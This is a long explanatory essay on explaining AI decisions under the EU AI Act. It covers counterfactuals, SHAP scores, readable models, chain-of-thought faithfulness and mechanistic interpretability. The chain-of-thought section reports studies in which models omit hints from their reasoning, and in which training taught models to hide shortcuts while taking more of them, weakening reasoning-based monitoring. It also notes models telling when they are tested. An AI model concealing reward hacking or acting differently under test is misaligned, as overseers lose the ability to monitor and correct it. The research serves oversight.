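A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. If *f* is the model, *x* the person's actual data and *c* the score needed, the task is to find the altered data *x*′ that

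minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ *c*

where *d* measures how different the two sets of data are. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* uses a version that is easier to compute. It minimises λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *y*′ is the desired output, and raises λ until the result is close enough to it.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 550 points, and *d* counts how many of the borrower's three values differ. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 560. A typical income would have raised her score only to 530, and a typical income and an older account together only to 540. So the explanation is that she would have got the loan if her record had shown no missed payment. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, she knows what to dispute. The Shapley values also rank the missed payment first, but they don't show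 whether correcting it would have been enough.

Running the model once more can confirm a counterfactual, so the statement is unlikely to be false, but it can still be badly chosen. One example is the applicant whose CV score fell because the tool treated caring as a sign that she is a woman. Perhaps her CV would have been read if she had listed a more senior job title, or if she had given travel as the reason for her career gap. Both statements are true, but only the second exposes possible sex discrimination, and the firm has an obvious reason to send the first. The minimisation does not prevent this, because the firm chooses *d* and can make a change of job title count as "smaller" than a change in the reason for a gap.

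Developers can also tamper with the search. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to require about equally difficult changes from two groups of people. When they altered the starting data slightly, the search found much easier changes for the favoured group. An auditor who compared only the original counterfactuals would have judged the model fair.

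### What a compliance score measures

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to turn such strengths and weaknesses into numbers in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They scored ten methods that work without access to a model's internals, choosing those that appeared in at least ten of 30 survey papers. Each method received a score from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

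- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation names only inputs that influenced the output, leaves out none that did, and covers the model's full rationale.
- **Robustness:** whether it stays the same under small irrelevant changes, and how well it resists manipulation.
- **Complexity:** whether it is short, and how detailed it is.

A legal expert among the three then judged which properties each provision requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. For example, an explanation under Article 86 must be short and stable but need not cover the full rationale, while the technical documentation under Article 11 must be detailed and cover the full rationale. A filter removes methods of the wrong type, so a method that can explain only single outputs gets no score for Article 11.

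SHAP's result for Article 86 shows how the formula works. It has 5 out of 5 on both required faithfulness properties, which gives 1.0. It has 4 on both robustness properties, which gives 0.8, and 3 for brevity, which gives 0.6. The average of the three groups is 0.80. The same formula gives these results for other methods:

| Method | What it produces | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Estimated Shapley values | 0.80 |
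| Anchors | A short if-then rule that nearly fixes the output | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.67 |
| LIME | A local linear formula | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 with Annex IV (0.76). For the technical file, Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and condensing it into a decision tree or a set of rules.

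A score of 0.80 does not mean that a method is 80% compliant, and the three researchers warn that scores don't prove compliance. A method with the lowest possible mark on everything would still get 0.20, because the formula divides by five. More importantly, the marks are judgements about each method in general. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then revised all of them against the literature. The rankings did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks.

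That omission matters for SHAP because its perfect mark for leaving out no influential input is hard to reconcile with the case of the overqualified applicant. There, exact Shapley values can be zero for both inputs even though either one could change the result. If SHAP's two faithfulness marks fell from 5 to 3, its score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just below the score for Anchors. The marks also apply to exact SHAP values, and the approximations many companies use can be less faithful.

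A vendor can reasonably use the ranking to decide what to try first, and LIME's poor result is reason for caution about that method. But the study does not score models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation.

### Models simple enough to read

The bank's model turns out to be one of those. This formula reproduces all eight scores:

score = 600 − 30 (low income) − 60 (missed payment) − 10 (new account) − 30 (low income and missed payment)

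Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Without the last term, this would be an additive model, which in general has the form

*f*(*x*) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *f*ᵢ can be a curve instead of a fixed number of points. The effect of income might rise steeply up to €30,000 and then level off, and the bank could print that curve on half a page. In an additive model, the effect of one input doesn't depend on the others, so the order in which the inputs change makes no difference. The new account lowers the borrower's score by 10 points however the effect is calculated. This mostly removes the dispute over attribution methods, though someone still has to choose a reference applicant.

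Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like this instead of black boxes with explanations attached. If an explanation matched the original model's output in every case, the company could replace the model with the explanation. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether their own case is one of them. Rudin also denies that simple models are usually much less accurate than complex ones on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns with meaningful headings such as income or age.

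The first part of that argument is a valid objection to LIME and other methods that imitate a model, but not to a counterfactual, which reports one result of the original model. Whether the second part is true depends on the data, and a bank can check it by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors.

A readable model also lets people find mistakes that accuracy figures don't show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively and fewer of them died. But a model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. Doctors could see the term for asthma and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned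 the same rule without anyone noticing.

A formula with 400 terms is hardly easier to follow than a neural network, and even a short formula can have an opaque input. If the bank replaced "missed payment" with a risk score bought from a credit agency, it could still read its own formula but would be in much the same position as the lender in the SCHUFA case, which could not explain the agency's score.

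CVs are harder still because they aren't organized as tables. A vendor could use a language model to extract a few facts, such as years of management experience, then apply a points formula to them. People could then read the formula, but not how the model extracted the facts.

### What a language model writes before it answers

Language models can produce their own explanation, called a chain of thought. A model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so reasoning written before the answer can influence it. But the text is not a log of the computation. The network's activations may already have determined the answer before the model writes any reasoning, and nothing in the process requires the reasoning to mention what determined it.

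A model's explanation of its answer can omit something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions given to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

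Those models are old now, but the distinction between the two studies still matters when using such text as an explanation. Korbak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when an ordinary model reasons because a prompt asks it to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. If the CV tool is asked after scoring "why did this applicant get 41?", its answer is an even weaker explanation, because it can't have influenced the score.

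Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage may be fragile. Two developments in 2026 support that warning.

First, training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26%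 more common.

These figures are worse in combination than separately. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the 126 at the end included about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone counting only the open shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement, even though the silent ones had quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was not part of any production model.

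Avoiding penalties on the written reasoning may not be enough. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for mentioning a form of cheating in the final output, and the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. If the CV tool's developer, in good faith, trained the model never to mention caring responsibilities in its answers, the training might also remove mentions of them from the reasoning without removing their effect on the score.

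The effect does not always occur, or at least is not always large. When OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, it looked for harm and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. The outside reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* was mostly convinced and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

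The second development is that newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as base models improved at predicting text, and also with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

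In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. But according to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control, and nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In December, the UK AI Security Institute described a similar trend across frontier models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on every frontier developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' unwritten reasoning improves as they get better at predicting text. Those figures would help a vendor that builds on such a model judge how much it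 can rely on the reasoning it sees.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Researchers had deliberately made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three after this training. This is promising for spotting misbehaviour, but less clearly a solution for explaining decisions, because a false reason can also be informative. "Her experience is too junior, so the score will be low" predicts a low score very well even if the real cause was the career gap.

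A company can test a chain of thought as it would any other explanation. If adding a career gap for caring to a CV lowers the applicant's score, and the written reasoning never mentions the gap, the reasoning is unfaithful on the most important point. If the reasoning attributes the low score to the gap, the company can remove the gap and check whether the score recovers. In both cases the evidence comes from altering the CV, and the reasoning only helps the company choose what to alter.

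### Which explanation meets which standard

The deployer, the affected person and NIST need different things from an explanation, so the same method can pass for one and fail for another:

| Method | Deployer: can staff interpret the output and use it properly? | Affected person: is it a clear and true account of how the result came about? | NIST: does it represent the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
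| Attribution (SHAP, LIME) | Sometimes, if staff know the reference and its limits | Not by itself | No |
| Counterfactual | Yes, for what would change a result | Often, if tested on the person's own data and fairly chosen | No, though it can give an accurate reason |
| Readable model | Yes | Yes, once somebody puts it in plain words | Yes |
| Chain of thought | Only as a suggestion to check | Not by itself | No |

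The standard for deployers is the easiest to meet, since on the permissive reading of Article 13 a good guide to the score scale may be enough. Adding an explanation of each score can make the output harder to "correctly interpret". A recruiter who sees "career gap: −9" beside a score will probably believe it, even if the figure depends on an arbitrary reference. A vendor that supplies attributions should first test them against altered CVs, and leave them out if they fail.

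Under the Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied", a company can't give the affected person an attribution or written reasoning that nobody has checked. The borrower's −45 is a correct Shapley value, but it averages over people unlike her, so a bank would mislead her by presenting it as the points she lost through low income. A tested counterfactual is better, but the company still has to look for the counterfactuals it would prefer not to find. If it has never checked whether caring, age or sex would have changed the result, the person may be unable to contest the decision on the strongest ground, even if what the company tells them about a job title is true.

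NIST defines explainability as a representation of a system's mechanisms, and of the four, only a readable model provides one. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals use only inputs and outputs. A counterfactual can still satisfy NIST's separate principle of explanation accuracy, because it gives a correct reason for the output. A chain of thought is the easiest of the four to overrate because it looks like an account of how the model produced the output.

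The bank's five-term formula therefore passes all three tests. Its staff can see how much each item lowers the score, and the borrower can learn that the missed payment took her below 550 and that her low income made it count for more. For NIST's purposes, the formula is the mechanism. The bank doesn't have to guess at any of this, but it still has to explain it to her in plain words and justify using income and account age at all.

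A large language model that scores CVs can pass the deployer's test under the permissive reading. It can also pass the affected person's test if someone has run the model on the right altered versions of that person's CV. It fails NIST's test because the vendor has nothing that represents how the model turned the text into a score.

Splitting the tool in two would help the rejected applicant more than any of the explanation methods. If the language model only extracted facts and a short formula scored them, the firm could send her the extracted facts. If they included "management experience: none" when her CV says she supervised people for years, she could point out the mistake without an explanation of why the model made it.

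## Can mechanistic interpretability produce evidence fit to file?

NIST defines explainability as a representation of a system's mechanisms, and a vendor that scores CVs with a large language model has none. Mechanistic interpretability tries to produce such representations. If the vendor put one in its technical file, an assessor would want to know whether another competent engineer studying the same model would have written something compatible. Today, two engineers' general accounts of how a model does something would often be incompatible. The same techniques can still support or refute narrower claims.

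### What the main techniques produce

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a small network that separately transforms the numbers representing each word.

The simplest way to study these parts is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The vendor could store the activations for 5,000 CVs, label each CV with the applicant's sex, and fit a formula such as

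P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

where *a* is the list of activations and training sets *w* and *b*. As with the embeddings on NIST's list, a formula that works on new CVs shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list confusing the two as the typical pitfall of probing and recommend following a probe with an intervention.

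Activation patching is an intervention of that kind. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean input, *x*, and store every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, *x*′, which lacks whatever should trigger the behaviour.
3. Run it on *x*′ again, but give one component, *k*, the activation it had in the clean run.

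The effect of the component is

Δ(*k*) = *F*(*x*′ with *k* patched) − *F*(*x*′)

where *F* is some measure of the output, such as a score. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, to test whether the component is necessary.

In the small network from the beginning, let the clean input be an applicant with both qualifications (*h*₁ = 2, *h*₂ = 1, score 0) and the corrupted input an applicant with only a degree (*h*₁ = 1, *h*₂ = 0, score 1). Patching *h*₂ changes the second applicant's score to −1, so Δ = −2. Patching *h*₁ changes it to 2, so Δ = +1. This correctly identifies *h*₂ as the part that lowers the score. But the network never gives a real applicant −1 or 2, because no real applicant produces those combinations of activations. Lan and colleagues warn that corrupted inputs can push a model into unfamiliar states like these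 and create spurious effects.

Circuit discovery repeats such tests across a whole model. The method ACDC treats attention heads and the small networks as points in a graph, and the flows of information between them as edges. It replaces the signal along one edge with the signal from a corrupted input. If the output hardly changes, it deletes the edge and moves on to the next. The rule for deleting edge *e* from the current circuit *C* is

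KL(*p*_full ‖ *p*_*C* without *e*) < τ

where KL measures how far the reduced model's output probabilities are from the full model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold τ. The result is a list of edges, and somebody still has to work out what they compute together.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. They rewrite a list of activations *a* as a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then try to rebuild the original:

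*f* = φ(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training makes *â* close to *a* while keeping few features active, and φ is a simple operation that sets many features to zero. Software then labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it. The output is a readable list of the features active for a given text, which might include "gap in employment" and "caring for a relative". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

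An attribution graph connects features into an account of one output. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the small network in each layer instead of reconstructing their own input. They replace those networks with the transcoders, run one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drop the weak links. For the rejected applicant, such a graph might run from "caring for a relative" through "woman" to a lower score. It would be the closest available match to the account that NIST's definition describes, but it would cover only one CV, and it would describe the modified model rather than the original.

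### How much of a large model have they explained?

Researchers have no agreed figure for what percentage of a model is understood. Interpretability results each cover one behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so it's hard to say what such a percentage would measure.

One of the better explanations comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who tested models on a copying task. They gave each model a random sequence of words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model had to supply the next word. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits with about 2.8% of the graph's 80,581 edges kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Without those edges, the model could hardly do the task. This is a good explanation of where copying happens in the model, but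 it doesn't cover anything else the model can do, and today's leading models are far larger.

The strongest evidence in the field still comes from narrow behaviours like this, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full mechanistic understanding of agents that carry out long tasks as far beyond current capabilities. It predicts that companies will instead comply with explanation rules by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls and approvals. Scoring a CV falls between copying a word and running a long project, but it depends on much of what a model has learned about jobs, people and language.

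Sparse autoencoders and transcoders apply to more of a model's behaviour, but their outputs are less dependable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested them on five families of small open models by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. When one word was changed to a synonym, GPT-2's autoencoder kept roughly eight or nine of the 20 in its worst-affected layer, while Gemma 2's kept about 15. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, GPT-2's autoencoder kept about two in its worst layer. In the paper's example, a minor rewording of a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture.

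Some of that change comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word changes. Its computation had presumably changed in those cases, so a faithful description of it should change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far GPT-2's autoencoder and transcoder diverged from the model under rewording. They found a substantial gap in every layer, and it widened in later ones. Attribution graphs have the same problem, because researchers can't yet trace circuits in the original frontier model, so they trace them in the replacement model instead.

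### Would two analysts file the same statement?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested circuit discovery as evidence for a technical file. The test used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers have studied this model and task together for years, so the test should favour the method.

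An analyst who looks for a circuit has to make several choices, including how to corrupt the input, how to switch off an edge, how to score the result and how small a circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and ran all the combinations:

6 discovery methods × 22 ways of removing and corrupting signals × 4 metrics × 3 thresholds × 2 prompt styles × 5 random samples = 15,840

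The plan had been to run 18,480, but one of seven documented discovery methods crashed every time. Of the 15,840 combinations, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold. Fixed computer code turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short statement modelled on Annex IV. The main version said which layers dominated and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. These were the most common statements:

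| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four others | 8.9% |

The probability that two analyses disagree is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

where *n* is the number of analyses behind each statement and *N* is the total. It came to 73.2%. The two leading statements attribute the same behaviour to opposite ends of the network.

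Mahale proposes a rule for filing. A provider chooses a tolerance α and may file a statement only if the most common statement's share of all defensible analyses is at least 1 − α. That share was 41.1%, so the evidence failed at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the last of which requires a share of at least 80%.

Agreeing on one setting in advance did not fix this. Even when two analysts used the same metric, the setting that mattered most, they still disagreed 59.4% of the time. Circuit size had a much larger effect. Disagreement fell to 27.1% when the circuits were the same size and the statement left size out.

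The headline figure of 73% is probably too pessimistic because it includes circuits with only ten edges. These produced about a third of the statements but got about 51% of the examples right, which is barely better than chance if the test was to choose between the two names in the sentence. A careful analyst would not file such a circuit. The other headline figure, 27%, is too optimistic because its average includes 2,692 circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges that never disagreed. Random sets of that many edges also produce only one statement, so this agreement means little. Among circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, pairs of equal size disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time.

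The apparent contradiction between "early" and "late" is also partly due to differences in circuit size. A ten-edge circuit near the output could lie entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit whose edges are mostly in early layers, so both descriptions could be correct. An assessor given only one would still have a very incomplete picture.

Mahale acknowledges that the study covers one small model and one task, and that nobody knows whether larger models would do better or worse. A second run, on Pythia-160m, had a published plan but no results when the paper appeared in August. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits because the other three rejected so many. At a fixed size, discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so they do carry real information.

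The filing rule measures only whether analysts agree, and they can agree on something false or empty. The statement "the model uses several of its layers" would pass at any tolerance, so an assessor would still have to judge whether a statement was worth filing. The provider also declares which settings count as defensible, so it could leave out those that give conflicting results. Mahale requires a citation for each setting and published code for the statements, which limits this manipulation but doesn't prevent it.

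### Does Annex IV ask for a statement about layers?

Annex IV requires a description of the system's "general logic" and an assessment of what people need to interpret its outputs, and neither has to identify which layers do what. Even on the demanding reading, under which the vendor must describe the rule its network learned, the natural answer is a rule such as "longer gaps lower the score". Knowing that early layers apply this rule wouldn't help an assessor judge whether it is lawful or accurate, or help a recruiter interpret a score of 41.

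Other attempts to turn the law into checks support the same conclusion. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the requirement for a design description into a check on architecture and design specifications, which must be traceable to risks and requirements. A vendor could pass that check with a good account of the tool's two stages.

The study is therefore mainly relevant to a provider that volunteers a circuit as evidence, or to a notified body that asks for one and must decide how much to trust it. It does not show that providers will fail to comply with Annex IV.

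Mahale also produced statements for people affected by a decision, based on Article 86, and these are closer to what a company might send. They begin by naming the part of the input that mattered. In the simplest version, only two statements were possible. The more common one appeared in 72.9% of analyses, and two analyses disagreed 39.5% of the time. If the same held for CVs, a firm that relied on one circuit analysis to tell an applicant which part of her CV lowered her score would run a serious risk of naming the wrong part.

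### Can several explanations of one network be correct?

The small network from the beginning gives 1 to applicants with exactly one of two qualifications, a function logicians call "exclusive or". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly larger network on the same function, with two hidden layers of three units each, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent readings, which are ways of assigning a logical operation to each unit, so this one small network had more than 45,000 explanations.

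Interventions can rule out some explanations. In the small network, one might describe *h*₁ as detecting whether an applicant has at least one qualification, or as counting qualifications. Both descriptions fit all four applicants if the reader may treat *h*₁ values of 1 and 2 alike. But if we hold *h*₂ at zero, the applicant with both qualifications gets a score of 2, as only the counting description predicts.

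Méloux and colleagues also tried this approach, using two different algorithms for "exclusive or". They searched the network for places where intervening on the activations had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched, in 159 places altogether, so the test did not single out one explanation. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so large models, which learn many tasks, may be less ambiguous than these experiments suggest. All of the networks were very small, and counting every explanation of a language model is impossible.

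Whether this matters depends on what the provider files. In all the perfect circuits, having both qualifications lowers the score, so the provider can safely state that. The circuits differ in the steps in between. A researcher can reasonably accept several accounts as long as each predicts and controls the model's behaviour, a view Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically. A court might be less willing to accept them. If the evidence fitted two explanations of the tool's penalty for caring, that it counts months in work and that it is biased against women, the vendor could not honestly file only the first.

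Different circuits can also amount to the same explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the copying task to extract 75 circuits from five models, changing only how common the words were. Circuits for rare words were usually larger, and two circuits from the same model shared between 37% and 79% of their combined edges on average. These differences could be mistaken for evidence that the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

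Further tests suggested the opposite. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words helped almost as much with the other groups, and hardly any reappeared when the researchers repeated the extraction. The edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers also built small models that used two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

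Mahale's 73% might therefore only count different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. The circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a fixed method, and their circuits all retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Mahale varied the method and included many circuits that performed badly. Together, the results suggest that an assessor should first ask how well a circuit does the task without the rest of the model, and only then whether another analyst would find the same edges.

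The answer to the first question also depends on how the analyst measures it. Some evaluations restore every connection from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which lets in information from outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this method raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit reported as 95% accurate could therefore be close to useless by itself.

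### Two published papers that contradicted each other

Disagreements like these have already appeared in published papers. Lan and colleagues describe two studies of how small networks learn group operations from algebra, such as combining rotations. Both studies passed peer review and looked credible, but they contradicted each other about the mechanism. A third paper later showed that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

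An assessor who had only one of the first two papers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Lan and colleagues therefore call for shared auditing guidelines, developed on a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism after a paper appears. They don't offer finished guidelines, and they say nobody should rely on such a system before people have tested and refined it in practice.

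In their worked example, an audit finds a flaw in a study that claims to have found the components that make a medical model flag possible heart attacks as urgent. The auditors find no problems with the data, the corrupted inputs or the code, and they can reproduce the main results. But the study measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the logits (raw scores) for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

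This can happen if a component only suppresses irrelevant answers. Suppose "urgent" and "not urgent" both have a logit of 2, and all other answers together have a logit of 3. The probability of "urgent" is

e² / (e² + e² + e³) ≈ 0.21

If patching a component lowers the last logit from 3 to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to about 0.47. But "urgent" and "not urgent" are still equally likely, so the component has not helped the model recognise a heart attack.

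A notified body with good engineers but no interpretability specialists could easily miss that. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, which notified bodies might eventually use to check what providers file. For now, a provider that files a patching experiment should report more than one metric and explain any disagreement between them.

### What partial evidence can settle

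In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses and guide repairs, and that researchers should judge their methods by the decisions those methods make possible. In one example close to the vendor's problem, patching activations may reveal that a model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details when it makes clinical predictions. A hospital can act on that finding without a complete account of the model.

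The vendor could do something similar with the test suggested earlier for its own scoring network, altering the information about sex in the language model's list of numbers and recalculating the scores. If changing the list to indicate "man" raised the scores of apparently female applicants, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the network ignores sex, whatever the full circuit looked like.

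Such a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. If the scores did not change, the network might still be getting the information from another part of the list that the probe missed. Language models can also compensate for damage. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup attention heads took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Orgad and colleagues concede that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

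Mahale's rule becomes more useful when a provider applies it to a narrow claim like this one. The vendor could repeat the experiment with different probes, ways of changing the information and samples of CVs. If 38 of 40 defensible versions showed that sex affected the score, the most common answer would have a 95% share, which would meet a tolerance of 5%. The file would contain a specific finding, the settings behind it and the two versions that gave a different answer. A notified body could repeat the experiment on the scoring network without interpreting a diagram of the whole model.

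An experiment of this kind also avoids the worst of the problem that Méloux and colleagues describe. Many circuits may be compatible with the result, but the claim does not depend on which is right. The intervention must, however, change only what the vendor thinks it changes. Orgad and colleagues recommend checking that unrelated behaviour stays the same, so the vendor should confirm that its change did not also affect, for example, the recorded years of experience.

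### Proofs based on a mechanism

A proof can turn an explanation of a model into a guarantee about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Testing all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. This counts as a proof, but it requires no understanding of the network, and it would be impossible for CVs because there are too many possible CVs to test.

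The researchers then studied the weights. They found that the attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it gives weight to. With this knowledge they could check far fewer cases:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

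Trying every input takes about four million times as much calculation as the proof in the second row. The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantees get weaker further down the table because each proof assumes the worst case for whatever its explanation leaves out.

This method is unusual as evidence because engineers who misunderstand the mechanism get a weaker guarantee but still a true one. An assessor could check the calculation without deciding which of thousands of circuits is the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the proofs it produces to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

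Every part of a network contains some activity that looks like noise. Suppose ten parts each add an unexplained error of up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice the errors mostly cancel, and their total is usually around 0.3 or less. A proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. With many more parts, the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unexplained error as a key obstacle to such proofs.

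Progress since then has been modest. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that such proofs, and newer methods that find circuits with provable guarantees, still work only on small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a neighbourhood of similar inputs, but its only demonstration across several layers is in an artificial model with up to four layers.

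Ladner and Althoff worked with real language models, one layer at a time; their verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. By retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder with verification in mind, they cut the largest error they had to allow for by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would survive rewording.

The vendor's scoring network is much smaller than a language model, so a proof about it might be feasible. The vendor could try to prove that small changes in the list of numbers never move a score by more than two points. But that would not show that the language model produces similar lists for a gap spent caring and a gap spent travelling. Accuracy would be harder still to prove, because the proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for the largest of four numbers but not for the best match for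 a depot manager's job.

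## Do auditors learn more from testing behaviour or from examining internals?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is free of a particular fault, so auditors have to rely on evidence, most of which comes from testing. They can calculate one limit of testing, but another is much harder to measure because some models can now often tell when they are being tested.

### What a clean test record proves

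Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

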